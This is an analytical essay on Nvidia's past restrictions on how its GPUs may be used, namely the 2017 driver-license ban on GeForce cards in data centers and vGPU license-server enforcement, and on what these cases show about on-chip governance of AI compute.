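# Nvidia's past limits on how its chips may be used, as precedents for on-chip governance

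## Why a chipmaker limits the use of chips it has sold

Nvidia, an American company, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Gamers buy them to render images, miners have bought them to earn cryptocurrency, and AI companies buy them in large numbers to train and run models. Governments have begun to consider features that would report or limit the use of these chips for AI. In the United States, the Chip Security Act now before Congress would introduce location checks for advanced AI chips, and one of its cosponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans another bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

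Nvidia has several times limited the use of chips it sold, for its own reasons. The chips could do more than Nvidia allowed, and it enforced these limits through license terms, software checks and altered hardware. How far these cases can serve as precedents for the on-chip governance that governments have in mind depends on why Nvidia set the limits and how well they worked.

On-chip governance means using features of a chip, its firmware or its drivers to monitor or limit what people do with the chip, in support of a law or an agreement. The term comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report uses it for secure physical mechanisms in the chip or the hardware around it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty such mechanisms into monitoring (finding out what a chip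 is doing), verification (proving a claim about it) and enforcement (constraining or penalizing a breach). Most of Nvidia's commercial limits belong under enforcement because they forbid, block or slow some use. The broader term "use limit" covers any restriction on what a buyer may or can do with a chip after the sale, whoever sets it and for whatever purpose.

Nvidia can restrict a chip it has already sold because it can keep revising the driver, the driver's license and much of the chip's firmware. The driver is the software on the host computer that lets the operating system and programs use the GPU. Anyone who installs it accepts a contract, called the driver license or end-user license agreement (EULA). Firmware is software that runs on processors inside the GPU, and the vBIOS is the firmware on a graphics card that sets the card up when the computer starts.

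### Two prices for nearly the same chip

The commercial reason for most of these limits is market segmentation, which means selling similar products to different groups of buyers at different prices. This works only if the seller has enough market power to set prices, the groups differ in what they would pay, and something keeps the buyers who would pay more from buying the cheaper product.

A chipmaker may find it hard to stop data-center customers from buying its cheaper gaming cards. Designing an advanced chip costs a great deal, while making another copy costs comparatively little, so a chipmaker has good reason to use one design in several products. A gaming card and a data-center card may therefore share much of their silicon, and a good part of the difference in price reflects who is buying. A data-center operator whose work would run well enough on the gaming card can save a lot of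 money by buying it instead.

Manufacturers sometimes damage part of their own output on purpose so they can sell it more cheaply to people who would not pay full price. Economists call the results "damaged goods", after Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996). The standard example is a laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990, half as fast as the existing model and much cheaper. According to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), an American computer magazine found that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down. The economist Hahn attributes the slowing to firmware instead. Buyers who needed speed went on paying for the fast model. Hahn also gives an example closer to Nvidia's business, Intel's 486SX processor, which was a 486DX with the math coprocessor disabled.

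Hahn notes that firms sell damaged versions of their products even when these cost as much to make as the originals, or more. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, finds that the practice can be profitable without any cost saving. It can also benefit buyers. Deneckere and McAfee show that it may be a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses. *Consumer Response to Versioning*, a marketing paper on when customers consider the practice unfair, credits it with lowering prices and giving many people access to products they could not otherwise afford. A use limit on a graphics card may therefore be the reason the card is sold at a low price.

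### How much a commercial limit can leak

Suppose that 100 gamers would each pay up to $400 for a card and 20 data centers would each pay up to $5,000, and ignore production costs. A chipmaker that must set one price will choose $5,000, because selling 20 cards at that price brings in $100,000, while selling 120 cards at $400 brings in only $48,000. If it can sell two products and limit the cheaper one so that data centers don't use it, it earns $40,000 from the gamers and $100,000 from the data centers, for a total of $140,000.

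If some data centers get around the limit and buy the gaming card, each pays $400 instead of $5,000, and the chipmaker receives $4,600 less.

| Data centers that evade the limit | Revenue from two products | Compared with the best single price ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140,000 | $40,000 more |
| 4 | $121,600 | $21,600 more |
| 8 | $103,200 | $3,200 more |
| 9 | $98,600 | $1,400 less |
| 20 | $48,000 | $52,000 less |

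Separating the buyers is still profitable when 8 of the 20 whom the limit is meant to stop (40 percent) evade it, but not when 9 do.

The example is, if anything, hard on the chipmaker, because it makes the gamers a small part of the business. With 1,000 gamers instead of 100, the best single price would be $400, which brings in $408,000 from everyone. Two products would bring in $500,000 if the limit held perfectly, and if all 20 data centers evaded it the total would fall back to the same $408,000. The chipmaker would have lost nothing except whatever the limit cost to build and enforce, and every data center that it did turn back would be a gain of $4,600. A firm with a large consumer business can reasonably bother with a very leaky limit. (The data centers come off worse here, since without the limit they would have paid $400. Not every case of segmentation is a Pareto improvement.)

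The limit also doesn't have to block a use outright. In the earlier example with 100 gamers, it might only make the gaming card awkward for a data center, reducing the card's value there from $5,000 to $1,000. At a price of $400, the data center would still come out $600 ahead by buying the gaming card. The chipmaker can match that advantage by cutting the price of the data-center card to $4,400, and it then collects $128,000 in total. The limit pays off as long as the gaming card is worth less than $2,400 to a data center, a little under half its unrestricted value. McAfee's general condition also depends on the value of the damaged product relative to the undamaged one. Inconvenience, legal risk and the loss of technical support can each lower the gaming card's value to a data center, even though none of them would stop a determined buyer.

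A security limit can sometimes succeed even if some users evade it, but it matters more who they are than it does for a commercial limit. In the commercial example, it makes no difference which 8 data centers evade the limit, since each costs the firm the same $4,600. A government that restricts AI chips usually has particular users in mind, and those users have the most reason to get around the restriction. The number of chips that escape also matters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips as the sort of number that a leading developer uses to train a system. If a government limited a million such chips and 40 percent escaped the limit, those 400,000 chips could fill several clusters of about that size. They might matter very little if they were scattered among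 thousands of small users, but they could defeat the purpose of the limit if one determined state held them.

Some security limits are useful even when people get around them, because they make a forbidden project slower or more expensive, or because their failures come to light and a government can respond. Ansari argues along these lines that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, but need not be tamper-proof. A chipmaker protecting its profit margins hardly needs even tamper evidence, because it will see the damage in its sales figures and can tolerate a good deal of it.

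### Whether a chipmaker would want to watch its chips

O'Gara and colleagues argue that market segmentation may give chipmakers a reason to welcome some governance features. Nvidia makes some chips for large-scale AI training in data centers and others for gaming. Customers have bought large numbers of the gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, perhaps because these chips are cheaper or to avoid products under export controls. A chipmaker that could monitor what its hardware was doing would be better able to keep each product to its intended use, so it may benefit from a feature that regulators also want.

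This argument is plausible, and it gives a company a reason to build such features without waiting for a law. But the company's interest matches the government's only while the offender remains a customer who could be paying more. In the example above, a feature that catches a data center using a $400 card and gets it to buy the $5,000 card instead is worth $4,600 to the chipmaker. If a government used the same feature to bar that data center from having either card, the chipmaker would lose a $5,000 sale.

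O'Gara and colleagues think the chipmaker's interests could align with the government's in the second situation too. If regulators could be confident about how chips were being used abroad, they might have less need to bar sales to whole countries, and the chipmaker would have more customers. They concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back their controls. CNAS proposed an explicit bargain in which the US Department of Commerce would promise access to export markets to firms that build in particular security features. Under either arrangement, the chipmaker accepts a limit in exchange for sales it would not otherwise make. That is a weaker motive than Nvidia had when it set limits to protect its own prices, and it depends on the government allowing those sales.

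### Willingness and ability

A precedent of this sort can be evidence about whether the firm wants the limit, and for how long, or about whether the firm can make it hold against people who want it gone. Willingness and ability are easy to confuse here, because a limit that has disappeared looks much the same from outside whether the firm dropped it or others defeated it.

A chipmaker may drop a segmentation limit that still works. The limit is worth having only while the price gap is worth protecting, and it also requires engineering and support, attracts bad press, and stops honest customers from doing some harmless things. If demand shifts, or a competitor sells an unrestricted card, the firm may decide to remove it. A government that relied on the limit for some other purpose would have no say in that decision.

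It is hard to judge Nvidia's ability to limit chip use from its past limits without knowing what kind of attackers they faced. A firm that can tolerate 40 percent leakage has no reason to pay for a lock that would prevent it, and Nvidia's limits were mostly aimed at gamers, miners and businesses looking for a bargain. CNAS notes that commercial versions of the relevant technology do not typically include defenses against well-resourced attackers with physical access to the hardware, and O'Gara and colleagues expect governance mechanisms to face such attackers. When hobbyists defeat one of Nvidia's limits, that is therefore strong evidence against using the same design for security, but fairly weak evidence about what Nvidia could build if it tried harder. If nobody broke a limit, that may be because nobody had much reason to try.

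How much a firm wants a limit largely determines how much it spends on enforcing it. One visible sign of that spending is where in the product the firm puts the limit.

### Where a limit can sit

There are roughly five places, from the shallowest to the deepest:

- **Contract.** The driver license forbids a use, and the chip itself is unchanged. The rule has force over buyers who fear a lawsuit or the loss of Nvidia's support, which includes most large companies, and very little over anyone Nvidia cannot find or sue.
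- **Driver.** The driver checks which card it is dealing with, or how the buyer has set up the machine, and declines to run or switches a function off. The weakness is that the driver runs on the buyer's own computer, where the buyer may be able to alter it or keep an older version.
- **License server.** This is a server that lends out software licenses over a network and takes them back. A function works fully only while the machine holds a license, so Nvidia or the customer's own administrators can let permission lapse long after the sale. The software that checks for the license still runs on the customer's equipment.
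- **Firmware.** The limit runs inside the GPU. If the chip accepts only signed firmware, meaning firmware with a valid cryptographic signature from the manufacturer, the buyer cannot simply rewrite it. Getting past the limit takes a flaw in the design, a leaked signing key, or some official version of the firmware that lacks the restriction.
- **Silicon.** The manufacturer leaves a function out of the chip, or disables it permanently before the sale. Software cannot restore a circuit that does not exist. For the same reason the manufacturer cannot lift the limit later, or apply it to one customer and spare another.

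Building a limit into firmware or silicon, rather than writing it into a license, generally makes it harder to remove and commits the firm to it more firmly. A firm can add or delete a license term quickly, but it has to settle a change to the silicon well before the chip goes on sale. The Senate's Chip Security Act, as introduced, leaves the choice of layer open by defining a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and physical devices, though the definition does not list a contract term on its own.

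Nvidia has set limits at each of these layers. The cases run roughly from shallowest to deepest, starting with a sentence about data centers in the driver license and ending with functions the chip lacks. The order is rough because some limits, including Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, worked at several layers at once.

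## The 2017 ban on GeForce cards in data centers

Late in 2017 Nvidia added a clause to the driver license for its GeForce and Titan cards, which it sells mainly to gamers and enthusiasts. Under the clause, the driver "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for "blockchain processing", which in practice meant mining cryptocurrency. The limit was only a contract term. Nvidia did not change the cards or make the driver check where a card was running.

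Accounts of when Nvidia added the clause differ by about a month. The Register's *Nvidia*, a news article from the first days of 2018, reports that a copy of the license in Google's cache dated December 31, 2017 lacked the clause. *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post on the forum of Lambda, a company that sells computers for AI work, gives the date as November 30. The earlier date is very probably right. Lambda's post takes that date from Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company, which told its customers about the clause on December 21 after Nvidia had written to it. By December 28, users of Octane, a program for rendering 3D images, were quoting the clause. The cached copy may have been out of date, or it may have been a different license. In *Nvidia's change of licensing terms*, a thread on a forum for machine-translation software, one user didn't find the clause on Nvidia's site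 until he changed the web address to request the GeForce version.

### Why Nvidia turned to the license

Around the time of the change, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a high-end gaming card, cost $699. The Tesla V100, then Nvidia's leading data-center card, cost $8,000 and up according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA EULA Update Forbids GeForce GPUs In Data Centers*, over $9,000 according to The Register, and nearly $10,000 according to Morris (2018), *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*. The figures probably vary because the V100 had no ordinary list price. Nvidia typically announces none for such cards, and corporate buyers often negotiate bulk deals, according to Del Sozzo (2026), *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. By these figures, the V100 cost 11 to 14 times as much as the gaming card. The ban also covered two cards priced in between, the Titan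 Xp at $1,200 and the Titan V at $2,999.

Nvidia had previously kept the two groups of buyers apart by limiting the speed of double-precision arithmetic on GeForce cards. Much scientific work requires these calculations on 64-bit numbers, but games hardly use them. According to The Register's figures, the V100 could do about 7 trillion such operations a second and the GTX 1080 Ti 0.355 trillion. At $9,000, the V100 delivered about 50 percent more double-precision arithmetic per dollar than the gaming card, so a laboratory that needed it had no reason to buy the cheaper product.

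Newer kinds of work, especially machine learning, need less precision. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018), Nvidia changed the license because customers had begun filling data centers with GeForce cards, and it could not slow the cards down for the new workloads without also slowing them down for consumers. An IT worker at an academic medical research facility told The Register that much of the data there did not need the precision of a Tesla card, and that gaming cards could be good enough.

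Sakura Internet had been offering this choice to students, startups and companies. In April 2017, according to its press release *さくらインターネット、「高火力コンピューティング」を時間課金で提供開始* (2017), the company began renting out GPU servers for deep learning, from 267 yen an hour. The cheaper models each had four Titan X cards. Sakura also rented out servers with Tesla P40 and P100 cards, which it recommended for their precision, memory bandwidth and reliability. From Nvidia's point of view, customers who chose the Titan X were data-center buyers paying a price meant for gamers.

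### Nvidia's reason, and the exception for miners

Nvidia gave a different motive. In a statement to CNBC, which DatacenterDynamics also printed, it said it had never designed GeForce and Titan cards for data centers, where machines run around the clock in stacked racks and have complex thermal and software needs. It said it wanted to discourage "potential misuse" of the cards in large companies. It added that Tesla cards came with enterprise support, a guaranteed supply and a three-year warranty that covered data-center work.

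This has some merit. In the comments on Slashdot's *Nvidia Wants To Prohibit Consumer GPU Use In Datacenters*, one reader complained about the time spent debugging machines full of gaming cards, some of which hung after eight hours of constant use.

If Nvidia was worried about heat and wear, it had as much reason to exclude cryptocurrency miners, who also run cards day and night, often in racks and in hot rooms. It could also have addressed concerns about reliability without forbidding anything, by refusing warranty claims on gaming cards used in servers. The IT worker who spoke to The Register thought most institutions would happily accept that, and objected only to the threat of legal action.

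Sales explain the exception better. Miners were buying a lot of graphics cards in 2017, and CoinDesk linked that demand to Nvidia's second-quarter revenue of $2.23 billion, up 56 percent from a year earlier. Hardly any miners would have paid V100 prices for work that a $700 card did well, so a ban on mining would have reduced GeForce sales and added few Tesla sales to replace them. An AI company might have complained but paid. A Reddit user quoted by HotHardware argued that Nvidia still had rivals in mining but had a monopoly in machine learning, so it could charge more there. Morris suggests that Nvidia regarded cryptocurrency as a bubble and was happy to take the sales while they lasted. HotHardware itself thought Nvidia was unconcerned because miners seldom found the more expensive GeForce and Titan cards cost-effective.

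None of this is proof, and Nvidia didn't explain the exception in its statements to these outlets. But under all three readings, the line falls between buyers who might pay for a Tesla card and buyers who never would, as it would if Nvidia were segmenting the market.

The exception also shows how easily a contract can distinguish between two uses of the same card by their purpose, even in the same building. Nvidia did this in half a sentence. To draw the same distinction technically, it would have had to make the driver or the chip detect what the card was calculating.

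### What the clause binds

Nvidia restricted the cards' use through its copyright in the driver and claimed no right over the cards themselves. The older GeForce license, *License For Customer Use of NVIDIA GeForce Software*, opens with the statement that the hardware "is sold" and that the license does not cover that sale. Nvidia keeps the copyright in the driver and only licenses it. Installing the driver means making a copy, which requires the copyright holder's permission. Nvidia grants that permission subject to limits. If the customer breaks them, the license ends automatically and the customer must destroy every copy. On this theory, a company that installs the GeForce driver in a data center infringes Nvidia's copyright as well as breaking a contract. The company still owns its cards but, as The Register observed, it cannot use their full potential without Nvidia's driver.

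Anyone who had installed a driver before the change had accepted the earlier terms, and Nvidia told CNBC that it would not hold people to the new ones unless they downloaded new drivers. Lambda interprets the license the same way in its post. This exemption was bound to shrink because newer cards need newer drivers. A GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, released in 2018, cannot run on any driver from before the ban. Commenters on Slashdot also pointed out that a data center cannot safely keep running old drivers once someone finds security holes in them.

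Most servers run Linux, and the older license let anyone copy and redistribute the Linux and FreeBSD drivers as long as they left the files unmodified. This permission overrode the rule that copies had to stay within the customer's own organization. It did not mention the data-center clause, which was in a separate list of limitations, so a data center running Linux was probably still in breach. But it might have had a better defense against a claim of unlawful copying, because Nvidia had permitted copying of the Linux driver so broadly.

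An Nvidia spokesperson told The Register that the company did not intend to prohibit non-commercial uses, or other research uses below "data center scale", but Nvidia never wrote this into the license. Under the older text, the license is the complete agreement and can be changed only in writing, signed by an authorized officer of Nvidia. A university that relied on the spokesperson's assurance therefore depended mostly on Nvidia's goodwill.

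The license does not define "datacenter." When The Register asked what the word meant, Nvidia's spokesperson acknowledged that there were many types, but said they were typically larger deployments, often in racks, that give many users access to GPUs that are always on. In its post, Lambda gives two easy cases: a small rack in an office server room, which is surely not a data center, and a warehouse full of servers, which surely is.

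Many users fell between the two. Phantom107 (2017), who was building an automated rendering service on GeForce cards, asked in *New NVIDIA EULA prohibits GTX/Titan cards in datacenters*, a thread on Octane's forum, whether it counted as a data center. A member of the Octane team replied that the term refers to cloud providers, not to any network of computers, and cited a definition from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. Phantom107 was relieved, but the definition covers facilities that provide "application, compute, and/or storage services", which could well include a website that renders customers' images. In any case, Nvidia had not adopted that definition and was free to ignore it.

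This kind of vagueness does a seller little harm. Cautious companies avoid borderline uses, and the seller can choose not to pursue a university it doesn't want to upset. A government that wrote a rule about AI chips in the same terms would have more trouble, because it would have to convince a court or another government that a particular site had broken the rule.

### Objections to the clause

The objections came mainly from customers and anonymous commenters, and no court appears to have ruled on any of them.

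Many people thought Nvidia was changing the terms of a sale after the fact. They had bought cards when no such clause existed, and now they had to accept it to get bug fixes. Nvidia's promise about older drivers is a decent formal answer, because nobody had to accept the new terms and the old driver went on working. In practice, though, a business that connects its servers to the internet has to take the updates. One Slashdot commenter asked what would stop Nvidia from deciding a few years later that V100 drivers were no longer licensed for data centers either, forcing customers to replace those cards too. The logic of the license would allow this, although Nvidia would presumably lose many customers.

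Others appealed to an owner's ordinary right to resell a card or use it for whatever they like. One commenter compared Nvidia to a brick-maker forbidding people to use a brick as a doorstop. But Nvidia restricted only the driver. An owner remains free to sell the card, write a new driver for it, or use Nouveau, an open-source driver that Nvidia did not write. How useful this freedom is depends on how good the alternatives are. Commenters who suggested Nouveau tended to add that switching to cards from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor, would probably be easier.

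Switching to AMD was not easy either. DatacenterDynamics reported that AI developers had widely adopted CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general calculations on GPUs, and that AMD's equivalent had been less successful. In the summer of 2017, AMD announced a partnership with the Chinese company Baidu to improve its software. A month later, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all announced that they would deploy Nvidia's V100. Some commenters argued that Nvidia was exploiting a near-monopoly in GPU computing and that regulators should investigate. Defenders answered that manufacturers everywhere sell good, better and best versions of a product, and that enforcing a copyright is not an offense. In American courts, though, people accused of infringement can argue that the owner is misusing the copyright to control something it does not cover, in this case the use of hardware. That argument gets stronger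 the fewer alternatives customers have.

Nvidia's license also discourages anyone from testing these arguments in court. Under the older text, Nvidia could suspend the license of any customer who took part in legal proceedings against it. The current license ends automatically if the proceedings concern the driver. A hosting company that sued over the data-center clause would therefore risk losing its right to use the driver.

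### Enforcement

Sakura Internet is the clearest known case. According to the company's notice to customers, which TechPowerUp reproduced in a rough machine translation, Nvidia had written to Sakura arguing that downloading the GeForce driver onto its Titan X servers infringed the right of reproduction under copyright. Nvidia urged the company to stop offering those servers. On December 21, 2017, three weeks after the license changed, Sakura was still discussing the claim with experts, but it suspended new orders for the Titan X models. It continued to rent out servers with Tesla cards. Sakura Internet's *高火力シリーズ 仕様一覧* (2025), a specification list for the same line of servers, lists V100 cards as of April 2025.

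Nvidia got what it wanted from Sakura with a letter. Sakura advertised its servers publicly, so Nvidia could discover the breach without monitoring. Sakura also had customers to reassure and relied on Nvidia for the Tesla cards in its other servers. A contract works well on a business in that position, whether or not the legal theory behind it is sound.

Evidence about other hosting companies is thinner. OVH, a French firm, was "studying the question", according to a user on the machine-translation forum. Hetzner, a German firm, once rented out servers with GeForce GTX 1080 cards. LowEndBox reported in February 2024 that Hetzner had returned to GPU servers with a professional card, the RTX 4000 SFF Ada. Hetzner's *Dedicated GPU Servers* lists that card and a larger professional model, and *Hetzner launches GEX45 GPU server for AI workloads* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a server from September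 2026 with another professional card. The switch is consistent with the license having pushed Hetzner away from GeForce, but Hetzner may have had other reasons, and no public statement connects the end of the GTX 1080 line with Nvidia's terms.

A single anonymous Slashdot commenter claimed that for a couple of years before the 2017 clause, Nvidia had not let companies that build computing clusters sell them with GeForce cards, so customers had to buy the cards at retail and assemble the clusters themselves. If this is accurate, the clause extended a restriction that Nvidia was already enforcing through its business partners.

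Nvidia told The Register that when it learned of an unlicensed use, it would work with the user to understand the reasons and find a way to meet the user's needs. It asked anyone who might be in breach to contact its enterprise sales department, which would be consistent with an aim of selling more Tesla cards.

The press does not seem to have reported any lawsuit by Nvidia over the clause. This is limited evidence of leniency, because both versions of the license send most disputes to private arbitration, and a company that complies after receiving a letter never reaches a dispute. Still, some companies have broken the clause openly. In *GeForce Software Licence*, an undated thread on Nvidia's own developer forum, a startup founder asked how LeaderGPU and iRender could be renting out GeForce cards, and added that LeaderGPU claimed membership in Inception, Nvidia's program for startups. The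 reply confirmed that customers who use GeForce cards in data centers violate the license, except for blockchain, but it did not address the two companies. The thread mentions RTX cards, which came out after the ban, so Nvidia had tolerated or overlooked the practice for at least some time.

Universities have also kept using GeForce cards in computing clusters. An April 2025 hardware list from the University of Tübingen (2025), in Germany, shows a cluster with 152 GeForce cards (30 servers with four GTX 1080 Ti cards each and 4 servers with eight RTX 2080 Ti cards each) alongside 32 of Nvidia's L40S data-center cards. Nvidia's assurance to researchers may well cover this use, depending on what "data center scale" means, but the cards work whether or not it does.

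Nvidia could tolerate that result because it gave up little by leaving a university alone, and the large hosting companies, where most of the money was, were the easiest to find and the most anxious to stay on good terms with it. The buyers a government most wants to stop are likely to be harder to find and less concerned about their relationship with Nvidia.

### The wording now in force

Nvidia has kept the ban. The current NVIDIA Driver License Agreement, dated February 25, 2025, covers all of its drivers, but under one clause GeForce and Titan software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". This license no longer includes the exception for blockchain. It is unclear exactly when Nvidia dropped the exception, and its Singapore website still carried the older text, exception included, in July 2026. If Nvidia made the change after September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining,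 it gave up very little.

The newer license is stricter in several other ways.

| Subject | Older GeForce license | License of February 25, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center use | Forbidden, except blockchain processing | Forbidden |
| Cards on which the customer may use the driver | GeForce and Titan cards the customer owns | The same |
| Commercial hosting | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the agreement expressly allows it |
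| Redistributing the Linux driver | Allowed if the files are unmodified | Allowed if the files are unmodified and each recipient gets the license |
| Checking compliance | No duty to help Nvidia | Customer must provide information that Nvidia reasonably requests |
| Past failure to enforce | Not mentioned | Does not prevent Nvidia from enforcing a term later |

A company that rents out GeForce servers therefore conflicts with the driver license in three ways. It provides commercial hosting, it probably does so from a data center, and its customers use the driver on cards they do not own. If Nvidia dropped any one of these terms, the business would still not comply.

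The duty to provide information is the closest the license comes to an inspection. Nvidia has a right to ask customers questions, but it has no independent way to check their answers. Under the term on past enforcement, companies that have rented out GeForce cards for years without hearing from Nvidia still don't have permission to do so, and Nvidia can object at any time.

Nvidia also uses license terms to protect CUDA. Developers have written translation layers, which let CUDA software run on other companies' chips and could weaken one of the main reasons to buy Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's license for its CUDA tools has forbidden users to reverse-engineer the tools' output in order to translate it for another company's chips. Its driver license similarly forbids users to translate firmware "into any other architecture or language". These terms bind only people who have accepted the license,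 so they may not apply to a developer who can build a translation layer without Nvidia's tools.

Both versions of the driver license also require the customer to obey American export controls, and the current text specifically mentions restrictions on destinations, end users and end uses. A customer who breaks export law therefore loses the right to use the driver, as well as facing legal penalties. The loss of that right is unlikely to worry anyone who has already smuggled the cards.

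## Virtual GPU licensing: a chip function that needs a renewed permit

The data-center clause in the GeForce license restrained only customers who chose to obey it. But Nvidia built its limit on sharing data-center GPUs among several users into the driver. If a license lapses, a GPU in shared use can slow almost to a halt, even though the company using it owns it.

Many companies run their employees' computers as virtual machines (VMs), computers simulated in software, with many VMs on each physical server. Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software gives each VM a share of a physical GPU. Nvidia's pricing guide lists three editions for graphics: Virtual Applications (vApps) for programs streamed from a server, Virtual PC (vPC) for ordinary business desktops, and RTX Virtual Workstation (vWS) for designers and engineers who use demanding 3D programs such as CATIA and SOLIDWORKS. A fourth product,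 vGPU for Compute, divides a GPU for AI training and similar work. Nvidia licenses it only through Nvidia AI Enterprise, a package of AI software.

Customers pay for these licenses on top of the price of the card, although the silicon can already do the job. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack*, even gaming cards had silicon that supported virtualization in 2021, but Nvidia disabled it in software. However, one reply in *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, defends the license because vGPU needs software on both the physical server and the VMs, which takes effort to develop and maintain. The fee presumably pays for some of that work, but prices also depend on what each kind of user can afford.

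### Editions and prices

Nvidia introduced the license requirement in September 2015 with GRID 2.0, as the product was then called. According to Nvidia's *GRID Licensing* (2016), the Tesla M6 and M60 cards needed a license to run vGPU, while the older GRID K1 and K2 cards did not. Owners of the older cards therefore lost nothing, and Nvidia avoided the complaint about changed terms that it later faced over the data-center clause.

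The first licenses came in three editions. Two VMs with the same amount of a chip's memory could need different editions, depending on how their shares were set up. An administrator could set up 2 gigabytes of an M60's memory as type 2B, which drove two displays and needed a Virtual PC license, or as type 2Q, which drove four displays and needed the higher Virtual Workstation license.

Nvidia now suggests these prices, which its resellers may vary:

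| Product | One-year subscription | Perpetual license |
|---|---|---|
| vApps | $10 per concurrent user | $20, plus $5 a year for support |
| vPC | $50 per concurrent user | $100, plus $25 a year for support |
| vWS | $250 per concurrent user | $450, plus $100 a year for support |
| AI Enterprise, including vGPU for Compute | $4,500 per GPU | $22,500 per GPU, with five years of support |

The AI Enterprise figures come from Nvidia's *Pricing*. A "concurrent user" license covers one person at a time, so a company with 1,000 employees, at most 600 of whom connect at once, needs 600 licenses. Qualified schools and universities pay $50 a year for vWS instead of $250. They and startups in Nvidia's Inception program pay a quarter of the list price for AI Enterprise.

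These prices let Nvidia separate buyers into more groups than it could by selling two kinds of card. A card with 48 gigabytes of memory, split into shares of 2 gigabytes, can serve 24 people. At list price, Nvidia collects $1,200 a year if they are office workers and $6,000 if they are designers. If the owner divides the card for AI work instead, the license costs $4,500.

Nvidia includes a five-year AI Enterprise subscription, worth $18,000 at list price, with some of its data-center cards, including the H100 PCIe and the H200 NVL. The owner may not notice the license until it expires. The bundle covers only the compute product. In *Does NVIDIA AI Enterprise include vWS, vPC, or vApps licenses*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a customer planning to install H200 NVL cards learned that virtual desktops on the same cards would need separate licenses.

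### How a virtual machine borrows a license

The customer first sets up a license server, which holds the pool of licenses it has bought, and generates a file called a client configuration token. The token contains the server's address. According to Nvidia's *vGPU FAQ*, it also carries a digital signature, which each VM checks to make sure that nobody has altered the address. The administrator copies the token to every VM. After that, the process needs no human attention:

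1. The VM boots and its share of the GPU works at full capability. The driver works out which edition that share requires.
2. The driver contacts the license server over an encrypted connection and requests a license. By default, the server identifies the VM by the address of its network adapter.
3. If the pool has a license to spare, the server lends it to the VM until a stated time.
4. The driver renews the license while the VM keeps running. In version 16 of the software, an administrator can set the loan to last anything from 10 minutes to 7 days, and the default is one day.
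5. When the VM shuts down, it returns the license to the pool for another VM to use.

According to Nvidia's guide to version 20, administrators can also tie the loan to a user's session, so that the VM borrows a license when the user logs in and returns it when they log out.

A VM that fails to get a license keeps trying. In a sample log in Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16, a VM that could not reach its license server retried several times a minute and obtained a license a little over a minute after the first failure. When the server was working but had no licenses left, the VM retried about every 100 seconds.

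A crashed VM can't return its license, which according to Nvidia (2025) then stays on loan for seven days. Companies that constantly create and destroy VMs, for example to test software, may therefore run out of licenses. Nvidia recommends shorter loans, but these make every VM more dependent on a working connection to the server. Any system of expiring permits has to strike the same balance between revoking permission quickly and tolerating network faults.

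Nvidia has also guarded against customers who might extend a borrowed license by turning back a clock. If the clocks on the VM and the server disagree, the VM may not get a license. This sometimes inconveniences paying customers, usually because one of the machines missed a change to or from daylight saving time. Nvidia (2026) still classes the failure as "Not a bug" because it is meant to stop clocks from running backward.

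### Sites without internet access

Nvidia's license system lets customers choose where to keep their licenses. With the Cloud License Service, Nvidia runs the server, and the customer's VMs reach it over the internet. According to *VSphere ML Accelerator Spectrum Deep Dive* (Denneman, 2023), most AI customers prefer this option because Nvidia handles maintenance. With the Delegated License Service, the customer runs the license server in its own data center, with no connection to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's guide to the license system, the customer downloads a file of licenses from Nvidia's website and loads it onto the server by hand. Customers can link as many as nine local servers so that another takes over if one fails.

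Since version 15 of the software, a VM without a network connection can also read its license from a file stored on the VM.

Until recently, Nvidia might have found it hard to withdraw licenses it had already sent to an isolated site. Since release 3.4 of the license system, the license file for a local server expires three years after the customer downloads it. Version 18 and later of the vGPU software require release 3.4 or newer. Customers could stay on older software, but Nvidia supports an ordinary vGPU release for one year and a long-term release for three. Even a customer with a "perpetual" license on a local server now seems to need a new license file from Nvidia every three years.

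If Nvidia stopped serving a customer, by choice or by government order, the customer's VMs that used Nvidia's cloud license server for AI work would keep running at full capability for up to seven days under the default settings. A customer with its own license server could continue until its subscription ended or its license file expired, which might be nearly three years away. A government that wanted to cut off an isolated data center quickly would need much shorter permits, and someone would have to deliver each new one to the site.

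Nvidia has already made its customers change licensing systems once. It withdrew its older license server on July 31, 2023, and told customers whose vGPU software worked only with that server to upgrade. It timed the withdrawal to match the end of support for the last version that depended on the server.

### Two machines without a license

What happens when no valid license is available depends on whether the VM has ever had one, and on the version of the software.

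| Software | VM that never obtains a license | Licensed VM that loses contact with its server |
|---|---|---|
| GRID 2.x (2015–2016) | Restricted from boot: 3 frames per second, resolution of at most 1280×1024, limited GPU resources | Works for up to 7 days, then warns that the license is expiring |
| vGPU 16 | Full capability for 20 minutes; then 15 frames per second and slower CUDA; after 24 hours, 3 frames per second, no CUDA and limited GPU resources | Works for up to 1 day, then warns that the license is expiring |
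| vGPU for Compute (current) | Full capability for 20 minutes, then computing at an idle level | Full capability for 7 days by default with the cloud server, then degradation |

The last row comes from *Licensing*, part of Nvidia's documentation for AI Enterprise. According to Nvidia's guide to version 13, the company had by then replaced the immediate restrictions of GRID 2.x with the steps at 20 minutes and 24 hours. It kept both steps in version 20.

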